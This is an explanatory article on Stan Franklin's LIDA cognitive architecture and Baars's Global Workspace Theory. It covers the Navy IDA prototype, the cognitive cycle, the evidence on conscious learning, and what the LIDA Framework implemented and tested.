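# Stan Franklin's LIDA architecture and Global Workspace Theory as a basis for artificial general intelligence

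## Global Workspace Theory and the origins of LIDA

LIDA (Learning Intelligent Decision Agent) is a cognitive architecture, a fixed design of memories and processes meant to produce the full range of a mind's abilities. Stan Franklin and his research group at the University of Memphis published the first papers on it in 2006. They took its central idea from Global Workspace Theory (GWT), in which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that content becomes conscious when it wins a competition and is broadcast to many specialised unconscious processes. Part of LIDA runs as software, and the rest exists only as written theory. Its developers have offered it as both a model of the mind and a foundation for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn and act competently across most kinds of task.

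Franklin (1931–2023) trained as a mathematician at UCLA and worked in general topology, the abstract study of continuity and nearness, where he introduced the notion of a sequential space. He later moved into computer science and then cognitive science. The earliest paper on software agents in his group's publication list, the University of Memphis' *Papers*, dates from 1994, when he was past sixty, and his book *Artificial Minds* followed a year later. He wanted to know how minds work, and he treated human, animal and artificial minds as cases of one thing. With his colleague Arthur Graesser, he defined an autonomous agent as a system that belongs to an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda. That agenda comes from evolution in animals and from the programmer in software. People and most animals fit the definition, and Franklin thought some mobile robots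 and many computer viruses did too.

### Baars's theory

Baars set out GWT in his 1988 book *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*. *In the Theatre of Consciousness* (Baars, 1997) lays out his starting question of why conscious capacity is so small when the brain runs an enormous number of specialised networks in parallel, almost all of them unconscious. People can hold only about seven unrelated items in immediate memory, and when a different story plays into each ear they can follow only one.

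Baars compared pairs of similar processes, one conscious and one not, a method he called contrastive analysis. The word "set" means one thing after "tennis" and another after "tools", and as far as Baars knew, nobody had shown people combining two words in this way without being conscious of them. People who look at 10,000 pictures for five seconds each can later tell them from new ones without having tried to memorise any. People who hear the activity of one of their own spinal motor neurons over headphones can learn within half an hour to make it fire in drumrolls, without knowing how they do it. Baars concluded that consciousness works as a gateway that lets very little through at a time but gives whatever passes access to almost any part of the system.

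The mechanism Baars proposed is a shared memory. A passage from his 1988 book, reproduced in the University at Buffalo's *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009), defines a global workspace as "an information exchange" that lets specialised unconscious processors interact. Processors compete or cooperate for access to it, with no central executive assigning the work, and those that gain access broadcast their message to every other processor that can interpret it.

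Baars took this design from artificial intelligence. In an interview with Ramsøy (2005), *Global Workspace Theory*, he credited Allen Newell's group, which built a speech-recognition system around a "blackboard" in the 1970s. Many specialised language programs posted their guesses about the incoming sound on this common memory and then, as Baars put it, voted on which guess was better. Baars said his own contribution was to combine the blackboard with the psychological evidence. Franklin later brought the idea back to artificial intelligence by implementing GWT in software. Because the design began as software, it is unsurprising that GWT can run on a computer, and this is only weak evidence that human minds work the same way.

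Baars's favourite metaphor for the theory is a theatre. The stage is working memory, the spotlight is attention, and the actors are thoughts, images and sensations competing for the spotlight. Only what is in the spotlight is conscious. The audience in the dark consists of unconscious routines and stores of knowledge, each of which interprets the message from the stage as best it can. The director and playwright, who work behind the scenes, represent what Baars calls "contexts", the unconscious expectations and goals that shape what becomes conscious.

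The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne had attacked what they called the Cartesian Theatre, the idea that experience comes together at a single point in the brain. Baars agreed that no such point exists and denied that his model needs one, since the content on its stage spreads to a large audience of routines. His reply seems fair, because none of those routines has to understand all of the content.

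Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point out in *A Case for AI Consciousness* that, in Baars's theory, content needs both a high level of activation and positive signals from the processors that receive the broadcast to stay in the workspace. Baars used this need for feedback to explain why people stop noticing what has become familiar.

### Two senses of "conscious"

Philosophers distinguish two senses of "conscious". A state is access conscious, in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's summary, to the extent that it is available for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. It is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Franklin's group uses the term "functional consciousness" for the role that broadcast content plays in attention, learning and action, which is close to the access sense.

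In their main account of the architecture, published in 2014, Franklin, D'Mello, Madl and colleagues claim only functional consciousness for LIDA and take no position on phenomenal consciousness in animals or machines. Their summary of GWT, however, includes the proposal that the winning contents are phenomenally conscious. Baars clearly had experience in mind, since he kept asking readers to consult their own inner speech, but he told Ramsøy that it was too early to expect any theory to give sufficient conditions for consciousness.

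Around 2001, in *"Conscious" Software Agents*, Franklin called his Navy program IDA "conscious" in the sense that it implemented GWT. He used quotation marks to distinguish this sense from sentience. He asked whether IDA was sentient and how anyone would support or deny such a claim, but left both questions open.

### The evidence from brain science

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped turn GWT into a claim about the brain. They describe a "global neuronal workspace", a specific neural circuit that evolved for the flexible sharing of information (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026). Its signature is ignition, in which one neural representation suddenly dominates the workspace and suppresses competing ones. By 2005, Franklin, Baars and colleagues could write in *The Role of Consciousness in Memory* that dozens of imaging studies had found widespread brain activity with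 conscious processes but not with unconscious ones. They gave the theory's growing empirical support as one reason to credit hypotheses drawn from a Navy personnel program that implemented it.

That support weakened in 2025, when the Cogitate Consortium published a direct test of the neuronal workspace against integrated information theory (IIT). Giulio Tononi's IIT identifies consciousness with the way a physical system integrates information, and its supporters look for consciousness mainly at the back of the cortex. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska et al., 2025) reports a study of 256 people using functional MRI, magnetoencephalography (which tracks the brain's magnetic fields) and electrodes inside the skull. Supporters of both theories had agreed with neutral researchers beforehand on what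 would count as a pass or a fail, and both Dehaene and Tononi co-authored the paper.

Workspace theorists expected prefrontal cortex to ignite when a stimulus appeared and again when it vanished, because both events change what a person is conscious of. IIT's supporters expected sustained synchrony within posterior cortex. Ferrante and colleagues found a general lack of ignition when the stimulus vanished, and prefrontal cortex represented only some aspects of what people saw. They also did not find the sustained posterior synchrony that IIT's supporters expected.

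Weak instruments do not explain the missing ignition. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) points out that the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the stimulus came on, and that other regions responded clearly when it went off. The consortium still declined to call either theory refuted.

In lectures at the Collège de France, the workspace theorist Dehaene (2026) challenged an older suspicion that prefrontal activity reflects a subject's decision or report and has little to do with perception. He relied mainly on a 2022 experiment by Kapoor and colleagues that used an ambiguous display that could appear to move up or down. The experimenters asked for no report and inferred the perceived direction from reflexive eye movements. Prefrontal neurons coding for each direction switched on and off with the perception, even when it flipped spontaneously. This is good evidence that prefrontal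 cortex carries conscious content, but it is not evidence of the missing response at offset. IIT's supporters read the consortium's results as showing that consciousness needs neither prefrontal cortex nor global broadcasting.

The consortium is analysing a second large experiment, according to Radboud University. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes parallel tests in animals.

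Franklin's group says that LIDA models the functional organisation of cognition, not brains, so a result about which part of the cortex does the broadcasting doesn't count against it. But a theory that draws support from brain imaging is also weakened when imaging results go against it. The offset result also bears on whether a broadcast happens at all, as well as where. Someone who watches a picture vanish is conscious of its vanishing, and on any version of GWT that content ought to be broadcast somewhere.

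### From seminar notices to Navy postings

LIDA grew out of Franklin's earlier work on email software. In 1996 his group described Virtual Mattie, a program that collected details from seminar organisers by email, composed the coming week's announcement and sent it to a mailing list that it kept up to date. The group then rebuilt the program around a global workspace, keeping its duties the same, and named the result Conscious Mattie, or CMattie.

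IDA (Intelligent Distribution Agent), which the group first described in 1998, had a harder job. The US Navy moves sailors to new postings at the end of each tour of duty, a process it calls distribution. According to Franklin's *An Autonomous Software Agent for Navy Personnel Work* (2003), some 280 staff called detailers handled these moves, weighing about sixty policies, job requirements, moving costs and the sailors' own wishes. The Office of Naval Research gave a grant, and Navy agencies together contributed about $1.5 million. Franklin's group built its version for one community of sailors, aircraft technicians.

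Suppose a technician writes to ask for a job on the West Coast and gives a name, social security number and pay grade. IDA can handle a few dozen types of message but has no general grasp of English. Small programs called codelets, each triggered by particular surface features of the text, identify the message type and fill in a template. IDA uses the name and number to retrieve the sailor's personnel record, then searches the Navy's list of open jobs and applies hard constraints to narrow it to a few candidates.

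Next it scores each candidate with a weighted sum:

fitness(job, sailor) = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ

Each function f rates the job on a single issue, such as moving costs or the policy on alternating sea and shore duty, and each coefficient c sets how much that issue matters. This weighted sum is ordinary operations research, and a spreadsheet could calculate it in one line. IDA calculates it in an unusual way. An attention codelet brings each value to the workspace for broadcast, the broadcast prompts an action, and the action writes down the next value. Franklin wanted a program that worked as GWT describes, and this took far more computing power. In 2003 IDA needed the most powerful processor generally available and nearly all the memory the machine could hold.

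IDA starts with the best-scoring job and builds a timeline in which the sailor leaves the current post on a certain date, takes leave, perhaps trains, travels, and arrives. The gap is zero if the sailor arrives within the job's time window, and each month outside the window adds one. If the gap is too large, IDA tries another departure date, and after several failures it may drop the job.

IDA chooses which job to offer using William James's account of voluntary action, which Baars had built into GWT. In this account, a person acts on any idea of an action that comes to mind unless an opposing idea turns up. In IDA, several codelets can propose jobs, each with its own preferences. One might put great weight on low moving costs and propose the second job on the list. If no other codelet objects or proposes a different job within a set time, a timekeeper codelet marks the job as one to offer.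 Two codelets could trade the same proposals forever, so each repeated proposal enters the competition with less activation and the timekeeper keeps shortening the wait. IDA then writes to the sailor, who may decline or ask for something else. A negotiation can take half a dozen messages, and if it fails, IDA assigns a job anyway.

Activation determines which coalition (a bundle of content that competes as a unit) gets broadcast. Franklin's description has no equivalent of the feedback from receiving processors that Baars required, so even the first large implementation of GWT simplified the theory.

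The published record gives no sign that sailors ever got their postings from IDA, which is best described as a working prototype that detailers tested. Franklin recounts that two years into the five-year project, the Navy asked instead for a population of software agents, one for every sailor (over 300,000) and one for every command. The group finished IDA as a basis for that system, except for the step of writing the final orders. Franklin wrote that he therefore had no exchanges with sailors actually seeking reassignment to report, only tests in which human detailers played the sailors. Two years after that account, Franklin, Baars and colleagues called IDA "up and running" and said that it had matched the performance of the Navy's detailers, but they gave no figures. The two statements are compatible if "running" means running in tests. The research organisation CNA (2022) was still proposing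 an assignment algorithm to the Navy and warning that a new policy would place extra demands on detailers.

### From IDA to LIDA

Franklin thought that IDA's design could take over the work of travel agents, loan officers and many other clerks, given "additional knowledge engineering". That engineering would have been substantial, because programmers had built IDA's knowledge of the job by hand, and even within the Navy each new community of sailors would have needed its own version. IDA could store a record of past events, but the version Franklin described did not learn new jobs by doing them.

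LIDA adds learning to IDA, and the L stands for "Learning". The conscious broadcast still recruits help with the problem at hand, but it also updates several memories at once, so that an agent can learn to recognise new kinds of object, remember episodes, acquire skills and learn what to attend to. The 2005 paper had already hypothesised that every human memory system relies on consciousness for its updating. LIDA also replaces IDA's built-in drives with artificial feelings and emotions as the source of motivation.

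The D in LIDA first stood for "Distribution", Navy jargon for assigning jobs, and the word stayed in the name after the Navy project ended. Titles in the group's publication list still used "Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent" in 2015, but by 2022 the D stood for "Decision". This kept the acronym while dropping a word that meant nothing for an architecture meant to cover minds in general.

As the project grew more ambitious, the theory came to cover much more than the software implemented. IDA already had this gap, and the 2005 paper distinguishes the running program from a larger "conceptual" model. For LIDA, Franklin and colleagues mark the distinction with subscripts, using C for the conceptual model, I for the parts implemented in software, and no subscript for both. They write that LIDA accounts for functional consciousness because the theory and the software each contain a mechanism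 for it, though the software's is much simplified. They write only that conceptual LIDA can model feelings, because no program yet does. They add that any software counterpart to a mental phenomenon is a very simple abstraction of the real thing.

In 2014, the group listed six design principles and noted which ones it had implemented. Four were in the software, including the functional consciousness mechanism and the repeating cognitive cycle in which LIDA perceives, attends and acts. The other two, motivation by feelings and the principle that governs learning, had not been implemented. The group had implemented procedural learning in LIDA's predecessor and was working on perceptual learning in a simulated infant vervet monkey that learns alarm calls. Otherwise, the learning for which LIDA is named was still conceptual eight years after the first LIDA papers.

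## How the cognitive cycle works

LIDA's developers treat the cognitive cycle as the basic unit of thought. In each cycle, an agent works out what is going on, attends to part of it, and then acts and learns. Slower kinds of thinking, such as planning a route, take many cycles. *A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial* (2016), by Franklin, Madl and colleagues, gives the most detailed description and covers the whole conceptual model. The modules run in parallel with no central clock. Only the broadcast and the choice of an action must happen one at a time.

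In *Motivations, Values and Emotions*, Franklin and Ramamurthy follow a teenage boy through a single cycle. He steps out of a classroom into the hall, looks left and sees Paul, a bully, walking towards him. The cycle ends when the boy steps back into the classroom.

### Understanding the situation

Sensory memory holds incoming data for tens of milliseconds in humans, while feature detectors pick out simple properties such as colour and shape. The results go to the current situational model, which represents what is happening now, and to perceptual associative memory, which LIDA uses to recognise things.

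Perceptual associative memory is a network adapted from Copycat, an analogy-making program by Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell. Its nodes stand for features, objects, categories, actions, events and feelings, and its links stand for relations such as causation or category membership. Feature detectors activate some nodes, and the activation spreads along the links. In the hall, the nodes for Paul, bullies and fear all become active.

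Each node has a current activation, which measures how relevant it is to the present situation, and a base-level activation, which measures how useful it has been in the past. If some combination of the two exceeds a threshold, the network copies the node into the situational model, so an agent should recognise familiar things on weaker evidence than unfamiliar ones. Both activations decay, but base-level activation decays more slowly in nodes many links from the edge of the network, which should make abstract categories outlast surface features.

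Whatever enters the situational model also cues long-term memory. Seeing Paul brings back the boy's last encounter with him and the fear and pain that went with it, and these memories can cue others. LIDA has two memories for events. Transient episodic memory lasts for hours or a day, and declarative memory can last a lifetime. The group defends this division with the example of someone who uses the same parking garage every day. The garage looks the same each time and is easy to remember, but memories of where the car stood on different days interfere with each other, so the driver needs a record that soon fades. New events go into transient episodic memory, and whatever survives until an offline period such as sleep passes into declarative memory.

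The software versions of both memories use sparse distributed memory, a design that Pentti Kanerva published in 1988. It represents each event as a long string of bits. There are far more possible strings than any computer could store, so a random sample of them serves as the storage locations. To store an event, the memory adds its bits to counters at every location that differs from the event by no more than a set number of bits. To recall an event, it totals the counters at the locations near the cue and takes a majority vote on each bit. An incomplete or noisy cue can therefore retrieve the whole event. Storing the same event again strengthens it, and similar events blur together because they share locations.

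Structure-building codelets, each looking for one kind of material, then add to the situational model. One might link an object to a category, and another might link it to an action it makes possible. Codelets can also use the conscious contents queue, a record of the last few tens of broadcasts that covers about three seconds in humans. If a codelet finds a new event in the situational model and a suitable earlier one in the queue, it can link the two as cause and effect. The number of broadcasts that contain an event also gives an estimate of how long it lasted.

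Codelets build far more structures than the agent can use. Most never get past the situational model, where they decay within tens of seconds. A codelet gains base-level activation when a structure it built reaches the broadcast, and slowly loses activation otherwise.

### Competing for the broadcast

Attention codelets search the situational model for particular kinds of content. When one finds a match, it puts the content into a coalition and adds that coalition to the global workspace. A default codelet selects the most active content. More specific codelets look for things the agent has learned to attend to, the results of its recent actions, or anything relevant to its current goal.

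A coalition's activation depends on four factors: how active its contents are, how well they match what the attention codelet looks for, the codelet's base-level activation, and how recently a very strong coalition won. After such a win, all attention codelets enter a refractory period and give new coalitions less activation until they recover. The tutorial gives no equation for combining these factors. The table below multiplies the first three and assumes that the codelets have fully recovered. The rule, the numbers and the two rival coalitions are invented for illustration.

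| Coalition | Activation of contents | Match | Codelet's base level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul approaching, with fear and remembered pain | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Bell ringing for the next lesson | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| New poster on the wall | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.12 |

The most active coalition wins, so the boy becomes conscious of Paul. As in IDA, feedback from the receiving modules does not affect which coalition wins. If the fear and pain were missing and the first coalition's contents had an activation of only 0.5, its total would fall to 0.36 and the bell's coalition would win.

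Timing can also change which coalition wins. Suppose Paul appears just after a very strong broadcast, when the codelets have recovered only half their strength. His coalition enters with 0.32. The bell rings a moment later, at 90 per cent recovery, and its coalition wins with 0.36. An agent that works this way can miss something urgent because it came too soon after a strong broadcast.

Any of four conditions can trigger the competition. The first is that a single coalition's activation passes a threshold. If the threshold here were 0.6, Paul's coalition would set off a broadcast at once. The second is that the combined activation of all the coalitions passes a higher threshold, which covers a busy scene where nothing stands out. The third is that no new coalition has arrived for a set time, and the fourth is that too long has passed since the last broadcast. Franklin and colleagues compare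 the fourth to meditation, in which something still comes to mind although nothing is pressing.

### Choosing an action

LIDA broadcasts the winning content to almost every module. Procedural memory responds with schemes, a format taken from Gary Drescher's work. Each scheme is a template with a context, an action, an expected result and a base-level activation, an estimate of how likely the action is to produce the result in that context. When the broadcast overlaps enough with a scheme's context, procedural memory makes a copy of the scheme, called a behaviour, and fills in the details. For example, seeing a bully and feeling afraid fits the context of a scheme for stepping back into the classroom.

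The behaviours compete in a behaviour net, which Pattie Maes designed in 1989. *LIDA* (Franklin, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2007) lists four sources of activation in the net: the behaviour's existing activation, the environment, feelings, and the agent's internal states. Behaviours also pass activation to each other. If the classroom door has swung shut, "step back" passes activation to "open the door", because stepping back requires an open door. "Open the door" passes activation forward to "step back", and "step back" inhibits "lock the door", which would make stepping back impossible. The net can therefore put steps in a sensible order without a separate planner.

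To win, a behaviour must suit the current situation, exceed a threshold, and have more activation than any other behaviour that meets both conditions. A single strong candidate, a high total activation across the net, or a long wait since the last action can trigger the choice. The winning behaviour specifies what to do but not how to move, so sensory-motor memory picks a motor plan and sets its values from fresh sensory data, which arrive through a channel that bypasses the broadcast. For example, a diner chooses the water over the wine before the brain works out which muscles to use.

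The choice also creates an expectation codelet, which watches for the result. The scheme's base-level activation rises if the result brings mostly positive feelings and falls if it brings mostly negative ones.

Some actions happen before the broadcast. A driver may brake and turn the wheel before becoming conscious of a car that has swerved in front. LIDA treats this as an alarm, in which a recognised danger goes straight to procedural memory. In walking and other automatic routines, each action triggers the next.

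### How long a cycle takes

*The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle* (Madl, Baars and Franklin, 2011) combines results from earlier experiments to estimate that one human cycle takes 260–390 milliseconds.

"The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle" estimates that perception takes 80–100 milliseconds. In epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls, brain activity had reflected an object's category about 100 milliseconds after the object appeared. Magnetic pulses to the visual system impaired sight most when delivered 80–100 milliseconds after an image appeared, and had little effect later.

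"The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle" (Madl, Baars and Franklin, 2011) puts the start of the conscious broadcast at 200–280 milliseconds after the stimulus. The estimate comes largely from studies that compared brain activity when people did and did not consciously see the same thing, such as a word hidden by a mask.

Choosing an action added 60–110 milliseconds. In one experiment, people had to change a planned eye movement at short notice. The movements they failed to change started 107 milliseconds earlier than the ones they changed, and Madl and colleagues took that gap as the time needed to select a different action.

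The total is the sum of the broadcast and action figures. This gives a reasonable rough estimate, but it combines times from different people doing different tasks. Most of the experiments used very simple stimuli and required no recall from memory. Madl and colleagues call their ranges working estimates and warn that tasks involving memory can take significantly longer. Their simulated agent averaged 283 milliseconds, but they had set its timing to fit the same evidence, so this average doesn't independently confirm the estimate.

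The group's other figures for the cycle's length vary. In 2014 it gave about 200–300 milliseconds, citing the 2011 work. The tutorial and *Embodied Intelligence* (2022) both give 200–500. *The Mind According to LIDA*, Franklin's online summary, gives 300–600 and also cites a review of the brain signals that accompany visual awareness, but it doesn't explain why its range is higher. The most likely reason for the spread is that some figures describe the simplest reactions, while others allow time for recall and harder tasks.

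The group also says that people run through five to ten cycles a second, which is possible only if cycles overlap. If a cycle lasts 300 milliseconds and a new one starts every 100, three are in progress at any moment, and the agent can perceive one thing while it selects a response to another. The upper figure fits poorly with the 2011 work, in which Madl and colleagues tie each conscious content to one cycle of a brain rhythm that repeats four to seven times a second. That allows at most about seven broadcasts a second, whereas the tutorial gives a rate of about ten.

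### Decisions that take many cycles

LIDA adopts IDA's version of William James's theory of voluntary action. In the group's 2014 example, a thirsty person thinks of drinking orange juice, but the objection that it is too sweet comes to mind. The person then thinks of beer, but it is too early in the day. The next thought is that the juice is more nutritious. When no further objection arises, the person settles on orange juice.

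In LIDA, the proposers, objectors and supporters are all attention codelets. Each thought has to win its own competition, so this exchange takes at least five cycles. The first proposal matches the context of a special deliberation scheme. If that scheme's behaviour wins, its internal action writes "drink orange juice" into the workspace and starts a timer. An objection stops the timer, and a supporting thought restarts it. Each new proposal gets its own timer. If a timer runs out, the proposal becomes a goal, and schemes for fetching a drink compete in the usual way.

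The 2014 design keeps IDA's two safeguards against endless argument and adds a monitoring process that can pick an alternative if the decision takes too long.

Daniel Kahneman distinguishes fast thinking from slow thinking. In LIDA, slow thinking is a long series of fast cycles, so the same machinery does both. The weakness is that the procedure doesn't add up the reasons for and against a proposal. A proposal succeeds if no objection wins the competition before time runs out, and a sound objection can lose to something more vivid. This seems a fair description of how people make simple choices, such as what to drink, but an agent would need something more for careful decisions. LIDA's conceptual model lets the agent build imagined scenes in the workspace and try out actions there before taking them.

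### What feelings do

A feeling in LIDA is a node in perceptual associative memory that is always positive or always negative, and its current activation gives its strength. Internal sensors activate the node for thirst, for example. Emotions are feelings about something, such as a boy's fear of Paul. Special codelets appraise an event and then attach an emotion to it. They assess whether the event matters to the agent, what it will lead to, whether the agent can cope, and how it fits with social standards.

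Feelings affect behaviour at several points in the cycle. The boy's fear helps him recall the last encounter and strengthens the coalition that contains Paul. It then adds activation to schemes that have fear in their context. Feelings can also change how an agent carries out an action, as when an angry person grips a cup differently from a happy person.

Franklin and Ramamurthy point out that a bacterium finds food without feelings, using a chemical mechanism that makes it swim further when nutrients increase. The group argues that feelings are more flexible than fixed rules. Many foods can satisfy hunger, and an agent can learn new ones. Fear of one thing carries over to similar things, so a programmer need not list every danger in advance. The argument is plausible, but Franklin and Ramamurthy warned that this part of the model could be difficult to build.

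Feelings also control how much an agent learns. Stronger feelings produce stronger memories up to a point, beyond which they interfere with learning. After each broadcast, perceptual memory can add or strengthen nodes and links, transient episodic memory records the event, and procedural memory adjusts its schemes. LIDA stores new items with little justification and lets most of them decay, keeping those that later broadcasts reinforce.

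### Does learning need the broadcast?

In the tutorial, Franklin and colleagues call consciousness "both necessary and sufficient for significant learning in unimpaired humans". The 2007 account claimed only that conscious awareness is sufficient.

In 2005, Franklin and colleagues argued mainly from the size of the effects. They cited the picture-recognition result that Baars had used, and people's ability to recall material they studied 50 years earlier. No reported effect of subliminal learning, from stimuli too faint or brief for people to notice, lasted nearly that long. People can also learn rules they cannot state, such as the grammar behind a set of letter strings, but in those experiments they are conscious of the strings themselves.

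This shows that conscious learning is powerful, but it doesn't show that the broadcast makes it powerful, because a stimulus that people notice is usually also stronger, longer or better attended than one they miss. Defenders of the claim can also use the word "significant" to set aside any small unconscious effect as mere priming, a brief influence on later responses.

Recent experiments on rewards and punishments mostly support the group's view. Earlier studies had reported that people learned to approach rewarding images and avoid punishing ones without consciously seeing them. *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* (2022) reports that such learning fails when experimenters control awareness rigorously. *Sensorimotor predictions shape reported conscious visual experience* (2021) describes an experiment in which each participant had 120 training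 trials with visible images and 120 with images hidden from awareness. The experimenters found strong evidence that participants had not learned which action went with which hidden image.

The 2022 review *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* describes an experiment in which people gripped a handle harder after subliminal images of larger sums of money. They already knew that a firm grip earned more, and nobody knows whether they could have learned this from the subliminal images alone. The result doesn't contradict LIDA's claim that learning requires the conscious broadcast, but it is hard to explain with LIDA's account of action. The channel that bypasses the broadcast carries details of the surroundings to guide movement, and the tutorial doesn't describe it as carrying the value of a reward.

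The most troublesome evidence comes from animals with blindsight, which respond to things in a part of the visual field that brain damage has apparently made blind. *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys* (2021) reports that monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side showed reliable conditioned responses to cues in the affected half of their vision. This is not a direct refutation, because monkeys cannot say what they experience and the tutorial's claim covers only unimpaired humans. But LIDA is meant to model animal minds too. If the monkeys learned from cues that never reached consciousness, the model would need a way to form simple associations without the broadcast, where all its learning currently starts.

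## What was built and what the tests showed

In 2011, Franklin's group released the first version of the LIDA Framework, a Java toolkit for building agents based on the implemented part of the model. The group used it for many of its later simulations.

### The LIDA Framework

A developer sets up an agent mainly by writing an XML file that lists the agent's modules and their settings. If the agent must press a button when a light turns green, for example, the developer adds a scheme for this to procedural memory, with a node for "green" as its context. This step takes no Java programming.

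Most modules work the same way whatever the task, and the Framework supplies a default version of each. The developer doesn't have to write the sparse distributed memory for recent events or the behaviour net for choosing actions. Sensory memory and sensory-motor memory depend on what the agent can sense and do, so the Framework supplies only a skeleton for them. The developer must write the code that detects a green light and the code that presses the button. Developers can also replace smaller parts, such as the rule for how activation decays, or rewrite a whole module.

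Every codelet runs as a "task" with a set duration, and a scheduler can run many tasks in parallel. Set durations let the group simulate experiments in which milliseconds matter, but an agent's reaction times then partly reflect durations its programmers chose. The group argues that running tasks in parallel helps an agent cope with complicated surroundings, but in 2014 Franklin and colleagues acknowledged that their agents were not yet advanced enough to test this.

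The Framework stores knowledge as graphs of nodes and links, which people can read easily but computers compare slowly. In the 2016 tutorial, Franklin and colleagues called this a significant problem, because LIDA agents compare structures constantly. Graphs also fit badly with deep neural networks, which usually output long lists of numbers. The group was developing a version called Vector LIDA that would use such lists as its basic data.

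### How much of the model runs

The table gives the developers' own assessments. The 2016 column covers the Framework unless it mentions individual agents.

| Component | 2014 | 2016 | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace and global workspace | Implemented | Implemented | – |
| Transient episodic and declarative memory | Implemented | Implemented | – |
| Procedural memory and action selection | Implemented | Implemented | New version that learns schemes (2023) |
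| Perceptual associative memory | Implemented, with hand-written nodes | Partly implemented | Version using neural networks (2023) |
| Sensory-motor memory | Under development | Partly implemented | – |
| Spatial memory | Under development | Partly, in individual agents only | Further paper (2018) |
| Learning | Conflicting statements | Partly implemented | Perceptual and procedural learning (2018–2023) |
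| Feelings and emotions | Conceptual | Conceptual | Simple feelings as motives in one set of agents (2023) |
| Voluntary decisions | Conceptual | Conceptual | Part of an unfinished agent (2023) |
| Alarms | Conceptual | Conceptual | – |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | Conceptual | Conceptual | – |

In 2016, Franklin and colleagues rated how fully 20 of LIDA's modules and mechanisms had been implemented. The Framework contained seven in full, seven in part and six not at all. Three of the missing six (spatial memory, the connection to a robot, and moral decision-making) had been partly implemented in individual agents.

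Some of these ratings are generous. The group counted action selection as fully implemented, but the model has four ways of selecting an action and the software had only the ordinary one, in which a broadcast prompts a choice within a single cycle. The software lacked voluntary decisions, alarms and automatic routines.

The 2014 account is inconsistent about learning. When discussing design principles, Franklin and colleagues count only IDA's procedural learning as finished, but later they write that the Framework already had episodic learning, the storage of new events. The most likely explanation is that sparse distributed memory strengthens repeated events automatically, so any agent with a working episodic memory already learns in a minimal sense. Nobody had yet checked either kind of learning against human data.

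Franklin and colleagues write in the tutorial that IDA "employs no learning", yet in 2014 the group cited a 2007 document for IDA's procedural learning. Given that date, the procedural learning was probably a late addition to IDA's code and not part of the Navy program.

The tutorial is also inconsistent about attentional learning. In one passage, the group says it has not yet developed a way to create new attention codelets, but in another it describes an agent that created them during an experiment. That agent may have used a special-purpose method that the group never added to the Framework.

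### Four simulated experiments

By 2014 the group had built four agents that repeated laboratory experiments first done on people. Franklin and colleagues wanted to find a single set of internal timings that would fit many different experiments without adjustment, which they argued would be substantial evidence for the model. The test is sensible because almost any model can fit one experiment if its builders can adjust the settings afterwards.

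The simplest agent watched a light and pressed a button when it turned green. Its reaction time averaged 283 milliseconds over 30 runs, compared with about 200 for adult humans. Its programmers wrote the button-pressing schemes by hand and left out long-term memory and structure-building codelets, which the task did not need.

They had also set the length of each phase from the brain research behind the group's estimate of the human cycle. The phases add up to between 240 and 410 milliseconds, so the model could not have matched the human figure with these settings. A model with three stages of the same lengths and no global workspace would have produced the same result.

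Franklin and colleagues suggest that people are faster because they expect the light and prepare to press, which the agent could not do. This is plausible, since people react faster to predictable events. A better test would have compared the agent with people who could not predict when the light would change.

In 1968 the psychologist D. A. Allport used a display to test whether consciousness comes in separate moments, like the frames of a film. A horizontal line jumped upwards through 12 positions, then the screen went blank for as long as the climb had taken, and the cycle repeated. People saw one line moving when the cycle was slow and 12 stationary lines flickering together when it was fast.

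Suppose consciousness comes in separate frames of 100 milliseconds each. If a full cycle takes 200 milliseconds, all 12 lines can fall in one frame and the blank screen in the next, so nothing seems to move. If it takes 100 milliseconds, every frame contains the whole cycle, and nothing seems to move either. At speeds in between, successive frames contain different sets of lines, so the lines seem to move. People who gradually speed the display up should therefore stop seeing movement at 200 milliseconds, while people who start with a very fast display and slow it down should begin to see movement just above 100. Allport found no significant difference between the two directions and concluded that consciousness does not come in separate frames.

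This was a problem for LIDA, whose broadcasts are separate events. The group's agent nevertheless reproduced Allport's finding. It detected no movement at a single cycle time, 96 milliseconds, when each line is on the screen for only 4 milliseconds. The programmers hard-coded a node for each of the 12 lines and two schemes for reporting movement or its absence, and the simulated environment changed the speed.

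The agent succeeded because old content can persist from one broadcast to the next until it decays, so its conscious moments overlap. The simulation therefore answers Allport's objection by showing that separate broadcasts are compatible with his data. It gives little support for them, however, because Allport's preferred theory, in which the conscious moment slides forward continuously, predicts the same result without any broadcast. Franklin and colleagues nevertheless write that the experiment is difficult to explain without a mechanism for functional consciousness.

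**Cued attention.** The next agent performed an adapted version of an experiment by Van Bockstaele and colleagues. Two white rectangles appeared on a screen, and one of them turned green or pink for 200 milliseconds as a cue. After a 20-millisecond gap, a black target appeared in one of the rectangles, and the agent had to report which side it was on. The agent took 360 milliseconds on average when the target appeared on the cued side and 380 when it appeared on the other. People also responded 20 milliseconds faster on the cued side.

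Van Bockstaele and colleagues concluded that the cue draws attention to its side of the screen. Franklin and colleagues explain their agent's result differently. If the target appears on the left after a cue on the left, the cue has already activated the scheme for answering "left", so the agent only needs to select and carry it out. If the target appears on the right instead, the agent must first activate another scheme, which takes an extra 20 milliseconds. The agent's advantage therefore comes from preparing a response, although the group had built it to support LIDA's account of attention.

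Asking people to report the target's shape instead of its side could distinguish between the two explanations, because the cue could still attract attention but could not prepare the right answer. The matching size of the gap is also weak evidence, because the time an agent needs to activate a scheme depends on durations its programmers set.

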